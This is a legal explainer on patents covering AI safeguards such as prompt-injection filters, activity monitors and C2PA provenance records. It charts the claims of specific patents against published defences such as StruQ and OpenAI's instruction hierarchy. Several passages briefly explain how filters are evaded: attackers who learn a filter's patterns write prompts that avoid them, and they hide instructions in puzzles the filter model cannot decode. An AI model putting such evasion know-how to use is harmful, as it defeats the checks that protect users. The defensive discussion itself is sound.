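# Patent risk to AI safety and security tools, and the defence of prior independent use

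## How a patent can stop a safeguard its developer invented independently

A patent gives its holder the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Patents can cover software, and companies now hold them on tools that keep AI systems safe and secure. A patent binds people who have never heard of it, including those who invented the same thing independently.

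Suppose users keep trying to trick a firm's customer-service chatbot into misbehaving. The firm's engineers write a filter that checks each prompt (the text a user sends) before the AI model receives it, and blocks any that look like attacks. They tell nobody how it works. More than a year later, a rival that has never seen the filter applies for a patent on the same method and gets it. The rival can now sue the firm for running its own filter. If the rival wins, it can collect damages and may obtain an injunction (a court order to stop using the filter), though American courts do not grant one automatically.

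Here, a safeguard is any tool that filters, monitors, restricts or marks what an AI system takes in, does or produces. Input filters screen what goes into a model, and output filters check its answers before anyone sees them. Activity monitors track what a system does over time, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs, and raise an alarm or stop the system. Prompt-injection defences counter what Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* describes as deceptive prompts that manipulate a model's behaviour. Content marking attaches a hidden signal or a signed record to content so that people can later tell where it came from.

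### What a patent covers

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It does not itself give the owner permission to use the invention, so the owner of a patent on an improved filter may still need a licence for the older filter it builds on. Under the U.S. Code's section *Infringement of patent*, anyone who makes, uses, sells, offers to sell or imports the patented invention without authority infringes. The "patented invention" is only the claimed invention, as the University of Iowa's *Claim Construction and Infringement* explains, and the claims are the numbered sentences at the end of the patent.

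A real patent shows how much turns on this. HiddenLayer, a Texas company that sells security software for AI, applied in March 2024 for the patent *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, and the American patent office granted it a year later. The abstract describes a program that judges whether a prompt is malicious and passes the verdict on, which is roughly what every prompt filter does. Claim 1 is much narrower. It covers a method with these features:

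- The program that analyses prompts runs in a monitoring environment remote from the one where the model runs.
- It uses at least two machine-learning classifiers, each trained to identify a different type of prompt-injection attack.
- Harmless prompts go through to the model and malicious ones do not.
- The response to a malicious prompt depends on which type of attack the classifiers found.

A filter infringes claim 1 only if it has all of these features. One that relies on a single classifier or treats every bad prompt alike falls outside the claim's literal wording. Courts can sometimes extend a claim to cover a close substitute for a missing feature, so a trivial change may not avoid infringement. Of the patent's 24 claims, claims 9 and 17 restate the same features as a computer system and the others only add conditions, so a filter that doesn't infringe claims 1, 9 or 17 doesn't infringe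 any of them.

Patents are also territorial. US patent law covers acts within the United States and imports into the country. A firm that runs its filter in California and Bavaria therefore faces both US and German patents, and defeating a US patent does not affect its German counterpart.

A developer can infringe a patent without copying anything. Under copyright law, two programmers who write similar code without seeing each other's work don't infringe each other's copyright, because each has created something original. Patent law has no general rule of that kind. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commil USA, LLC v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2015), a dispute over Wi-Fi equipment, Justice Kennedy called direct infringement a strict-liability offence, meaning that the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant.

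A supplier's state of mind does matter when its customers do the infringing, for example when a vendor ships a filter for others to run and the patent covers only a method of filtering. The patent owner must then show that the vendor knew of the patent and knew that its customers' acts infringed it. A warning letter can make the vendor aware of the patent. The Supreme Court held in the same case that the vendor's honest belief that the patent is invalid is then no defence.

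Stanford law professor Mark Lemley notes in *Where Are All the Prior Art Users in Patent Cases?* (2025) that almost all patent suits target independent inventors rather than people accused of copying, so the firm that built its own filter is not an unusual case.

### Why inventing first is not enough

American law used to favour the first inventor. Lemley explains that a defendant could then defeat a patent by showing that somebody else in the United States had made the invention earlier and had not abandoned, suppressed or concealed it. To prove this, the defendant had to find notebooks, letters and prototypes. Congress later replaced "first to invent" with "first inventor to file", which took effect on 16 March 2013, according to the American patent office's guidelines (USPTO 2013). Most other countries already used this rule.

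The date that now counts is the day the application was filed, or the filing date of an earlier application on which it validly relies. The patent *GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures* relies on an application of 28 May 2024. A court would judge the novelty of anything properly described in that earlier application as of that day, even though the newer application came later. A developer who published the same training method in the autumn of 2024 would have been too late to affect the patent's novelty.

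To be valid, a patent must cover something that was new on its filing date. Under the U.S. Code's novelty rule, an invention is not new if somebody had already patented it, described it in a printed publication, used it in public, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. Another person's earlier patent application also counts from its filing date, even though the public could not read it until the patent office published it. Lawyers call all of this prior art. The invention must also not have been obvious from the prior art to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

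The rule has an exception for an inventor's own publication, which does not block a patent if the inventor files within a year. Someone else's disclosure during that year does not block the patent either, if the inventor had already made the same thing public.

Even if a firm's engineer is the first to build a working filter, a later inventor can still patent it unless the firm has already filed a patent application for it, published it, sold it or used it openly.

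### The three answers

When the rival's letter arrives, the firm can reply in three ways.

The firm can compare its filter with each feature of the patent claim and argue that at least one is missing. The patent owner has to prove infringement, and one missing feature is enough to defeat the allegation. But this argument covers only the current version of the filter. If the missing feature is a second classifier, an upgrade that adds one may bring the filter within the claim.

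The firm can argue that the claim is **invalid** because the invention was already known, or obvious, on the filing date. Courts presume that a patent is valid, so the firm needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". If the firm succeeds, the patent holder can no longer enforce the claim against anyone. Lemley points out that this gives a defendant more leverage in settlement talks than a defence that protects only that defendant. It also helps the defendant's competitors for free, which is one reason defendants who find good prior art sometimes take a cheap licence and keep quiet.

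A prior-use defence lets an earlier user keep using the invention while the patent stays in force against everyone else. Congress widened the American version in 2011 to soften the move to a first-to-file system. Under the U.S. Code, secret internal use can qualify if, among other conditions, the commercial use began at least a year before the patent's filing date.

A firm can plead all three together, and Lemley rejects the idea that the third admits infringement. The firm only has to argue that if its filter infringes now, it was already doing the same thing before the rival filed. But the first and third answers can conflict. Suppose the original filter had one classifier and the present one has two. The present filter may infringe, and the original does not support the third answer, because the firm was not yet using what the rival claimed.

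### Published, sold or kept secret

Suppose the firm switched its filter on in February 2023. The rival applied for a patent in June 2024 and received it in early 2026. How well the firm can challenge that patent depends on what it did with its method before June 2024.

| What the firm did | Is it prior art against the rival in the United States? | What the firm can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published the method in March 2023 | Yes | The claim is invalid |
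| Published it in January 2024 | Yes, unless the rival had made the same thing public first | Usually, the claim is invalid |
| Sold copies from March 2023 under confidentiality agreements | Probably | The claim is invalid, with some legal doubt |
| Ran it secretly on its own servers from February 2023 | No | No infringement, or prior use |
| Ran it secretly and published in September 2024 | No, the publication came too late | No infringement, or prior use |

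In the last two rows, the firm can still challenge the patent with someone else's prior art, if it can find any, but its own work does not help.

A confidential sale probably counts as prior art, even against a patent sought by someone other than the seller. According to the MPEP's *On Sale* (2022), part of the American patent office's manual for examiners, the Supreme Court decided in 2019 that an inventor's confidential sale can count as prior art under the present statute. That case, however, concerned an inventor whose own sale defeated the patent. In a footnote in *BASF Corporation v. SNF Holding Company*, an appeal about a process for making polymers, Judge Lourie (2020) takes for granted that a third party's secret sale of a device blocks a later inventor's patent on the same device. This supports applying the rule to sales by third parties, but the appeal arose under the pre-2013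 statute and the decision did not depend on that point.

What the firm sells also matters. Carrying out a process for pay can count as selling the process, and Lourie cites an offer to treat oil-refinery waste as an example. A third party that sells only the products of a secret process does not put the process on sale. A vendor that charges customers for screening their prompts looks more like the waste-treatment business. The firm with the chatbot looks more like the seller of products, because it sells conversation and keeps the filter behind it hidden. These analogies come from heavy industry, and a court might treat software differently.

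The highest board of the European Patent Office ruled in July 2025 that a product on the market can be prior art even if others cannot reproduce its inner structure, according to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 ("Solar cell")*. Copies of a filter on open sale could therefore count as prior art in Europe even if no buyer could work out how to rebuild it. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a filter that customers reach only over a network.

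Secret use was the main issue in the polymer case. Celanese, a chemical company, had run a Japanese firm's process at its plant in Virginia under a 1985 licence that required secrecy. BASF applied for a patent on a polymer process in 1996, obtained it the next year, and sued a competitor, SNF, in 2014. SNF replied that Celanese had been using the invention for years. The trial court agreed and held the patent invalid, but the appeal court reversed. Judge Lourie reasoned that a process a third party has successfully concealed is not prior art, because it adds nothing to public knowledge. Whether Celanese had concealed its process was a question for trial, since local officials and potential customers had toured the plant and newspapers had published pictures of the inside. A use can count as public if nobody tries to hide it, even if visitors do not see every detail.

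An AI company's safety filter is unlikely to leave prior art, because few outsiders see how it works. It runs on the company's servers, and the staff who understand it may well have signed confidentiality agreements. A user whose prompt fails can guess that a filter exists, but not that it consists of two classifiers in a separate environment. Developers often keep such details secret on purpose, because an attacker who knows which patterns a filter looks for can write prompts that avoid them.

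Lemley considers the possibility that companies keep less secret than they suppose, since they now write nearly everything down and courts have accepted product catalogues and conference slides as publications. He doubts that this changes much, because so many companies still go to court over trade secrets.

The firm also cannot keep its method secret for years and then patent it once a rival appears. Lourie quotes a 1946 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor who exploits a finished invention commercially "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". A firm that profits from a secret method for more than a year before filing loses its own chance of a patent, but its secret use does not stop someone else who invents the method later from patenting it.

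### Competitors and firms that only sue

Some patent owners, such as HiddenLayer, also sell safeguards. In a company post, *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation*, Pearcy (2025) counts 25 granted patents and 31 international filings. Fourteen of the granted patents cover ways to protect language models, including defences against prompt injection, and others cover model integrity, live monitoring and encryption. Pearcy presents the portfolio to customers as proof of technical depth, and such patents may rarely be used for anything else. A patent owner that sues a competitor can gain a great deal by forcing the competitor's product off the market. But the owner also sells products, so a defendant with its own patents may be able to countersue.

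Firms that only license patents and sue over them have no products that a defendant could accuse of infringement in return. They usually want payment, and they can wait for it. Lemley, drawing on a study of when patent owners sue, writes that such firms often hold back until a technology has matured and the defendants are making good money from it. A patent lasts about twenty years from filing, so a patent filed in 2024 on a prompt filter could still lead to a lawsuit in the early 2040s. A developer claiming prior use would then have to prove what its filter did in 2023 with whatever code and logs it had kept.

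## What patent records show, and how to check a safeguard against them

Patent offices publish the patents they grant, so developers can search for patents they might infringe before a warning letter arrives, though there are many to search. *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, reports 37,808 generative-AI patent families in 2025, up from 18,862 in 2024. A patent family groups the applications for one invention across different countries. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), from the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, counts grants for AI of every kind and reports 107,279 worldwide in 2025, up 83 percent in three years.

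In *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen examines US patents in one class of the patent classification system, which covers neural networks and other machine learning. Cohen counts more than 32,000 grants in that class in 2025, up from 426 in 2008. Only 53 lawsuits filed in US district courts in 2025 involved patents from the class.

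None of these totals counts safeguard patents separately, and the classification system makes such a count hard to produce. For example, Preamble, a company that sells AI security tools, has a patent on protecting language models from prompt injection. The patent's classification codes cover neural networks and language processing, but none of them marks it as a security tool. Anyone who wanted to count safeguard patents would have to read the patents themselves.

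One vendor's patents give a rough idea of scale. HiddenLayer had 14 patents on protecting language models in October 2025, so at least that many existed across the field. Pearcy also lists 56 American applications that the company had pending or planned to file. These counts come from HiddenLayer's marketing.

### Why many patents may block little

Most of the patent families WIPO counts will never affect a firm that runs its filter in California and Bavaria. WIPO counts a family once an office publishes an application, and many applications fail. Most families also cover only one country. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, only 3,297 of the 2025 families (under 9 percent) had been published in two or more jurisdictions. China produces the most generative-AI patents, and according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), Chinese applicants mostly file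 at home.

Those applications still count as prior art in the United States and Europe once they are public, so the large number of Chinese filings makes it harder for later applicants to patent the same ideas in either place.

The number of patents also doesn't measure how broad they are. A hundred patents on prompt filters might each require some unusual combination of features, so a simple filter could infringe none of them, while a single broad claim could cover nearly everyone's filter.

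Cohen's figures work out at about one lawsuit for every 600 grants. This ratio is not the chance of a lawsuit, because suits filed in 2025 often rest on older patents, and disputes settled privately with a licence don't appear in court records.

 

Cohen expects the number of suits to rise, as it did with smartphones in the years after their launch. The cases so far concern things like detecting vaping and analysing heart ultrasound images, which have little to do with AI safeguards. The vast majority of concluded district court cases ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a ruling that the patent was invalid.

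OpenAI and Anthropic file few patents. Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 27 US applications from OpenAI in 2025 and 7 from Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are on WIPO's list of the ten largest owners of generative-AI patents that year.

### Describing the product and searching the records

A freedom-to-operate analysis checks whether a planned product falls within patents in force where a company will make, use or sell it. The firm with the chatbot would start by writing down where text enters its system, how the filter decides that a prompt is malicious, what happens next, and whose servers run each part. Details that seem trivial to an engineer can decide the outcome. For instance, whether HiddenLayer's claim on prompt classifiers covers a filter depends on where the filter runs and how many classifiers it has.

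The firm should also list the upgrades it plans and the countries where it has servers, developers or customers.

The next step is to search for patents, but keywords alone can miss relevant ones. When Preamble first applied for a patent in May 2022, it called the attack "command injection" because nobody had yet coined the term "prompt injection". Searchers therefore also use classification codes, the names of competitors and inventors, and the documents that each patent cites. For example, Patent Leaderboard's inventor page *Tanner Burns* leads to nine HiddenLayer patents from 2024 alone.

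Even a perfect search misses recent applications because, according to WIPO, they are typically published 18 months after filing. A firm that searches in December 2026 will usually not see first applications filed in the second half of 2025 or later, and any of these could become a patent that covers its filter.

Some US applications stay secret until the patent is granted. An applicant that doesn't seek protection abroad can ask the patent office not to publish the application, and the office grants some patents before the 18 months are up. HiddenLayer's patent 12,111,926 has the suffix B1, which means the office had not published the application before granting the patent, so a search the day before the grant would not have found it.

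The other gap comes from **continuations**. While an application is pending, its owner can file another one with the same description and different claims, and keep the original filing date. According to Patent Leaderboard, the American patent office granted Preamble's first patent, number 12,118,471, on 15 October 2024. A week earlier, Preamble had filed a continuation, which became patent 12,614,079 on 28 April 2026. A developer who checked the first patent in late 2024 and found no problem would have had to check again. Owners can also write the new claims to cover a competitor's product, provided that the original description supports the wording.

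### Charting Preamble's claim

Preamble (2024) announced that its first patent gave the company exclusive rights to conduct the "mitigation of prompt injection" in AI models that accept text. The patent's claims determine what it covers, not the announcement, which read literally would include every prompt-injection defence in the United States.

A claim in a continuation can be much narrower than those in the original patent. Justia's *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* reproduces the continuation, patent 12,614,079, which has the same description as the first patent but its own claims. The exercise below uses claim 1 of the newer patent. It doesn't establish that anyone infringes that claim, or that anyone is clear of the older patent, whose claims need a separate chart.

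A **claim chart** sets each element of a patent claim beside the matching feature of a product. Two published defences are useful to compare because both separate trusted text from untrusted text.

Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, published StruQ in 2024. Its software puts the developer's instruction in one part of the input and outside data, such as a web page, in another. It marks each part with reserved tokens (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. The researchers also trained the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, so that it learned to ignore them.

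OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's system message highest, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as a web search (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new instruction hierarchy could make AI models harder to fool*). OpenAI trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

| Element of claim 1 | StruQ | Instruction hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| A processor sorts the input into trusted and untrusted instructions | Arguable: it separates the prompt from the data but doesn't look for instructions in the data | Arguable: it ranks messages by source |
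| It tags both kinds, using token vectors that indicate the source | Arguable: reserved tokens mark each part | Arguable: labels show who sent each message |
| One token set represents trusted instructions and a second represents untrusted ones | Probably absent: both parts use the same ordinary vocabulary | Probably absent, for the same reason |
| It modifies the input to show which instructions the model should obey and which it should disregard | Arguable: the markers do this only because of the training | Doubtful: the model can follow harmless instructions of low rank |
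| It removes the untrusted instructions from the input | Apparently absent: it deletes fake markers and leaves the planted instruction | Apparently absent: the text stays in the input |
| The model carries out the trusted instructions | Present | Present |

The removal step is the clearest difference. In both designs, the malicious instruction reaches the model, which has learned not to act on it. Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, notes that OpenAI's researchers chose not to have the model refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless and refusing them makes the product worse. This choice is hard to reconcile with a patent claim that requires the system to disregard and remove such instructions.

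Preamble might reply that "remove" in claim 1 includes stopping the untrusted instructions from having any effect. Claim 5 adds that the processor deletes these instructions before they enter the model. Courts usually assume that a dependent claim adds something, so "remove" in claim 1 could mean more than deletion in advance. The description gives this reading only limited support, since it also describes a step in which the model receives the input "with the untrusted instructions removed".

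The same kind of argument weakens one of the developer's points. Claim 2 adds that the two token sets are incompatible, and claim 3 gives them separate dictionaries, so claim 1 probably covers sets that overlap. A lawyer might still argue that two parts written in the same vocabulary use only one set, but this argument is weaker than the one about removal.

A lawyer would then read Preamble's correspondence with the examiner. If Preamble added the removal step to get the patent, it usually could not argue later that a substitute for removal is close enough to infringe.

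A developer who reads only the abstract and the first claim can misjudge what the patent covers. The abstract mentions reinforcement learning, a way of training a model with rewards and penalties, but claim 1 doesn't require it. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't put a firm outside the claim, and using it, as OpenAI does to teach the hierarchy, isn't enough to infringe. Claim 17 covers a similar method but leaves out the final step, in which the model carries out the trusted instructions. This matters to a vendor whose filter sits in front of somebody else's model.

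A firm also needs to update the chart when its product changes. If it uses the hierarchy and later adds a filter that finds and removes suspicious instructions in retrieved web pages, the product may now include the removal step that was missing. Developers have good reason to combine defences in this way, because each has weaknesses. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a filter has to be fast, so it often relies on a weaker model than the one it protects, and attackers can hide instructions in puzzles that only the stronger model can decode.

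### Testing whether the patent is valid

If a claim appears to cover the product, the next step is to look for prior art that is early enough to count. Preamble relies on two provisional applications dated 4 and 12 May 2022, which are preliminary filings that secure a date. StruQ and the instruction hierarchy both came out in 2024, too late to be prior art against the patent. The developer needs prior art from before May 2022, and a prior-use defence would need commercial use from about May 2021.

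A developer could argue that Preamble's method was an obvious application of an old computer security idea to language models. Preamble's own description compares part of the method to a protection that stops a computer from running data as code. It mentions the Burroughs 5000, a 1961 computer that attached a hidden tag to each word of memory to show whether it was code or data. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, also says the attack resembled older injection attacks and credits the team's knowledge of secure coding for the solution.

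But many good inventions look obvious afterwards. In May 2022 hardly anyone had noticed the problem, and Preamble told OpenAI about it privately only the day before making its own first filing. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the public release to 22 September 2022. A court might decide that recognising the problem was a large part of the invention. The old machines also kept code and data apart in hardware, whereas a language model reads everything as text. The developer would need clear and convincing evidence to win in court.

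Preamble can rely on the date of its May 2022 provisional applications only if they describe what it now claims. If they leave out the two token sets, for example, the effective filing date of that claim moves to 4 May 2023, when Preamble filed the full application. That makes another year of prior art available. It includes ChatML, a format that OpenAI published in March 2023 to label each part of a conversation with its source, unless Preamble had already made the same thing public. A developer should therefore get the provisional applications early.

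The examiner's search could be improved. The five papers listed on the newer patent deal mainly with offensive language, safe chatbots, cyberbullying and text labelling. None of their titles is about separating commands from data.

### Other patents on prompt filters

A patent's title can make it sound much broader than it is. HiddenLayer's patent 12,111,926, *Generative artificial intelligence model output obfuscation*, looks at first like a patent on screening prompts. Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation* (2026), on a site that republishes correspondence from the patent office, sets out claim 1. The method must:

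- receive prompts from several requesters and determine that they are malicious or would produce unwanted behaviour;
- for some of them, let the model answer, have a second, different model rewrite the answer under "obfuscation instructions", and return the result;
- for others, block the requester's network address.

A filter that only refuses bad prompts does not do what the claim describes, and neither does one that rewrites answers but never blocks an address. The claim suits a defender who wants to mislead attackers with altered answers.

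HiddenLayer is also seeking a broader patent through a pending continuation, which describes a proxy, a program that passes messages between users and the model. Claim 1 of the continuation no longer requires blocking addresses. A developer who judged the granted patent to be no threat could still fall within the new claims if the patent office allows them, so the application is worth monitoring.

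US patent 12,340,000 is titled *Prompt injection detection for large language models*, which could describe many products in the field. Patent Leaderboard lists it under Cisco, with a grant date of 24 June 2025. A developer can't tell from the title or date what the patent covers. In the Preamble and HiddenLayer patents, the most important features appeared only in the claims, so a firm that sells a prompt detector would need to chart Cisco's claims in the same way.

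### How examiners narrow these claims

Applicants often start with broad claims, and examiners object to them. For example, the software company Micro Focus claimed an AI program that monitors prompts and outputs, spots anomalies and takes some action. According to Prosecution Insights' *Reviewing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Prompts and Outputs to Identify Malicious Behavior* (2026), the examiner found these basic steps in an earlier application by Jones.

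Micro Focus then limited the action to four possibilities, such as quarantining an application or killing a thread (stopping one running task in a program). The examiner rejected the claim again, this time combining Jones with an application by Mantin that described blocking a user's session. The examiner treated blocking a session as equivalent to killing a thread. Even if one disputes that comparison, Micro Focus filed in July 2024, too late to patent the basic idea of monitoring prompts and reacting to bad ones.

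CrowdStrike, a security company, applied in August 2023 for a patent on replacing parts of a database response with stand-in tokens before a language model sees them. Prosecution Insights' *PREVENTION OF PROMPT INJECTION ATTACKS ON LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS* (2026) reproduces the amended claim, which makes the replacement depend on a check for malicious content. The claim would not cover a product that replaces every name and number without such a check. In response to the amendment, the examiner withdrew the objection that the method wasn't new, but still rejected the claim in February 2026 as an abstract idea, reasoning that a person could do the work with pen and paper.

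Microsoft met similar resistance when it tried to patent a method that transforms untrusted text, explains the transformation to the model, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside. Prosecution Insights' *PREVENTING ATTACKS ON GENERATIVE MODELS* (2026) records that an amendment overcame the obviousness objection. But in March 2026 the examiner issued a final rejection because the claims were unclear and covered an abstract idea. Despite the name, Microsoft can still amend the claims again or appeal, and the examiner indicated that they would be allowable if Microsoft solved those two problems.

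Earlier work has been an obstacle to other applications. Prosecution Insights' *PROMPT INJECTION ATTACK DETECTION IN RESPONSES FROM LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS* (2026) records the final rejection, for obviousness, of an application from Intuit, which makes accounting software. Another application, from Cisco, was in its third round of examination in 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *EARLY DETECTION OF PROMPT INJECTION ATTACKS USING SEMANTIC ANALYSIS* (2026).

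These few files don't show how often such applications succeed, but they help a developer. The rejections point to prior art that may also work against a granted patent. The amendments also show what applicants had to give up, and courts generally don't let a patent owner reclaim it.

### Eligibility after *Recentive*

An invention can be new and still be ineligible for a patent. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it eligible. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, applied this rule to machine learning.

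Recentive's patents covered the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to assign programmes to television stations. The company admitted that it had not invented a new kind of machine learning. It argued that its contribution was to apply the technique to these tasks, with models that it retrained as new data came in. The court held the patents ineligible. Retraining is a normal part of machine learning, and a claim does not become eligible by doing a human task faster or by applying a generic model to a new kind of data.

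That reasoning threatens claims that amount to "train a classifier to recognise malicious prompts". A claim to a method that changes how the model handles instructions has a better chance, because its owner can point to a technical improvement. Preamble's separate token sets might count as one. Tagging text as trusted or untrusted looks more like sorting information, and a court could decide either way, as courts did with older email filters.

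The patent office has since been more welcoming to AI applications than *Recentive* might suggest. In August 2025 it reminded examiners not to call a step "mental" if a human mind cannot practically perform it. It also told them to reject a claim as ineligible only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible. In September 2025 an appeals panel that included the office's director, John Squires, set aside a rejection of a Google DeepMind application for ineligibility in *Ex parte Desjardins*, but left a rejection for obviousness in place. The application covered a way to train a model on new tasks without the model losing what it had learned before. The panel treated this as an improvement to the model itself and warned against excluding AI inventions as a category. The office made the decision binding on its examiners that November.

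The CrowdStrike and Microsoft rejections came after all this, so the change has not made every prompt filter eligible for a patent. HiddenLayer's continuation was also rejected on eligibility in 2026. The examiner reasoned that a person could read a prompt, judge whether it was malicious, and cross out parts of the answer. Much of that reasoning would also apply to the patent HiddenLayer already holds, although that patent's claim adds the step of blocking an address.

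Courts do not have to follow the patent office's guidance, so a court can still invalidate a safeguard patent under *Recentive* even if the office granted it under a generous policy. A defendant can sometimes raise this argument at the start of a lawsuit, before the expensive exchange of documents begins, which makes it one of the cheaper ways to defeat a weak patent.

### Challenging a patent at the patent office

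A developer doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to contest a patent. The American patent office offers three main procedures:

| Procedure | When a developer can use it | What the developer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Post-grant review | Within nine months of the grant | Almost any ground, including eligibility and unclear claims |
| Inter partes review | After that period, and no later than a year after the patent owner serves a lawsuit | Lack of novelty or obviousness, based on patents and printed publications |
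| Ex parte re-examination | At any time while the patent is enforceable | The same grounds, but the challenger takes little part once it begins |

The nine months ended in July 2025 for Preamble's first patent and run until 28 January 2027 for the newer one. A developer who doubts the newer patent's eligibility can raise that issue at the patent office until that date, and only in court afterwards.

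Invalidity is easier to prove in the reviews than in court, because the challenger only has to show that it is more likely than not. But a challenger who loses a completed review can't go back to court with arguments that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. A challenger also can't base an inter partes review on a competitor's secret use or on an unpublished product, so old notebooks and server logs are of little use there.

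These reviews became harder to get in 2025. The office can refuse a petition even if the prior art is strong, and that February it withdrew a policy that had limited such refusals when a court was already hearing a dispute over the same patent. In June it began to count a patent's age against the challenger, on the theory that owners have settled expectations once a patent has been in force for about six years. Safeguard patents from 2024 or later are too young for that to matter much yet. In October Squires took over decisions on whether to begin a review.

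That month the office also proposed rules to restrict inter partes review further. They would bar a review if a court or the office had already upheld the claim, or if a court was likely to rule on validity first. A challenger would have to give up its novelty and obviousness arguments in other proceedings. A developer should check the current rules before counting on a review, since the director can change much of this practice without Congress.

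Even if the patent office agrees to review a challenge, the challenge may well fail. Cohen finds that owners of machine-learning patents have at least partly prevailed in a majority of proceedings before the office's trial board. Defendants have done better in district court. Cohen takes this as a sign that these patents are more vulnerable on eligibility, which inter partes review doesn't cover, than on novelty or obviousness.

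### Redesign, license, challenge or accept the risk

Redesigning software is often the cheapest way to avoid a patent. A firm worried about HiddenLayer's patent on rewritten answers, for example, could refuse malicious prompts instead. But a redesign can make a safeguard worse. If leaving malicious instructions in the input is the safest choice legally but removing them is safer technically, the patent does harm even if nobody sues.

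A licence makes sense if the claim clearly covers the product, the patent looks strong and the owner asks a reasonable price. A challenge suits a firm with good prior art and enough at stake to justify the expense. Many firms will accept the risk, especially if the claim matches the product poorly or the owner has never sued anyone. A firm that does so should record its reasons and set a date to review the decision.

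Costs vary widely with the number of patents and countries. As a rough guide, a narrow search costs a few thousand dollars, and a lawyer's written opinion on one patent often costs more than ten thousand. A broad analysis for several countries can reach six figures. Under the patent office's January 2025 fee schedule, a petition for inter partes review of up to 20 claims cost $23,750 to file, plus $28,125 if the review went ahead, before any lawyers' fees. A lawsuit that goes to trial often costs millions.

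A small developer doesn't have the resources to compare its product in detail with every patent that mentions prompts. It can read only the independent claims, discard any patent whose independent claims each require a feature the product plainly lacks, and send the rest to a lawyer. A volunteer who maintains a free filter may be unable to do even this.

### What changes once a developer knows about a patent

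Some companies tell their engineers not to read patents, because knowing about a patent can make infringement wilful and lead to higher damages. A company that infringes unknowingly still owes damages, which under the U.S. Code must at least equal a reasonable royalty. A court can as much as triple the damages. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court reserved such increases for egregious conduct, typically deliberate infringement, and told courts to consider what the defendant knew when it acted.

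A search can therefore create evidence against the company that ordered it. If an engineer finds Preamble's patent and writes to a colleague that "we do exactly this", and the company carries on without asking anyone, that message could be the patent owner's strongest evidence.

Still, staying ignorant of patents is a poor strategy. A firm that doesn't know about a patent is liable for ordinary damages and can face an injunction. If it suspects a patent exists and deliberately avoids confirming it, courts can treat that wilful blindness as knowledge. A firm that stays ignorant also learns of the problem only after customers depend on the product, when a redesign costs the most.

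Knowing about a patent does not make infringement wilful by itself. A firm that charted the claims before launch and honestly concluded that an element was missing has a good defence to a charge of wilfulness, even if a court later disagrees. An honest belief that the patent is invalid can also help, although it is no defence to a charge of causing customers to infringe. The U.S. Code bars a patent owner from using a firm's failure to get a lawyer's opinion to prove wilfulness.

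Firms usually compromise by having a lawyer handle the search. Engineers explain how the product works, the lawyer compares it with the claims, and their exchanges normally stay confidential. If the firm later relies on the lawyer's opinion to show good faith, it generally has to disclose the opinion and related communications to the patent owner.

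## The KeeeX lawsuit over the C2PA content-provenance standard

In June 2025 the French company KeeeX sued OpenAI, Adobe and others over C2PA, a free technical standard for recording where digital content comes from. The lawsuit is the clearest example so far of a patent owner suing over a safeguard that many AI companies share. A search for patents on AI safeguards would probably have missed KeeeX's patent, EP 2 949 070, because its first claim describes a way to check whether a file has changed and mentions neither AI nor images.

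### How C2PA works

The C2PA standard is named after its publisher, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *KeeeXed Out*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the case, the coalition's steering committee includes Adobe, OpenAI and Truepic, which sells tools for verifying photos.

C2PA attaches a signed record to a file. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if even one bit of the image changes. It puts the hash in a record along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. When an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a second record that describes the crop, contains a hash of the new version and links to the first record. Image generators can also attach these records, and OpenAI does so for images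 its models make.

Anyone who receives the file can check it. The checking software finds the record, confirms who signed it, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. If the two differ, the file has changed since it was signed. Without the signature, a forger could alter the picture and replace the stored hash with one that matches the altered version.

A valid record shows only who signed the file and what they recorded about it, not whether the picture shows something true. A missing record proves little, since a screenshot of the picture, for example, doesn't include the record.

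Writing a hash into the file it describes changes the file, so the hash no longer matches. C2PA avoids this by leaving the record that contains the hash out of the calculation. KeeeX's patent describes a similar method.

### Claim 1 beside a C2PA check

ip fray's *UPC gets world’s first serious patent lawsuit against OpenAI*, on a patent-news site, gives claim 1 in English. The table compares it with the way C2PA software checks an ordinary JPEG picture that carries its record inside the file.

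| Element of claim 1 | C2PA check | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the file for its "identification fingerprint", using a marker | Looks for a labelled section holding the record, which contains the hash | Arguable: the "fingerprint" would have to include a hash inside a signed record |
| Calculate a fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file except the bits of the stored fingerprint | Calculates a hash of everything except the whole record | Arguable: the record contains much more than the hash |
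| Compare the two fingerprints | Compares the two hashes | Present |
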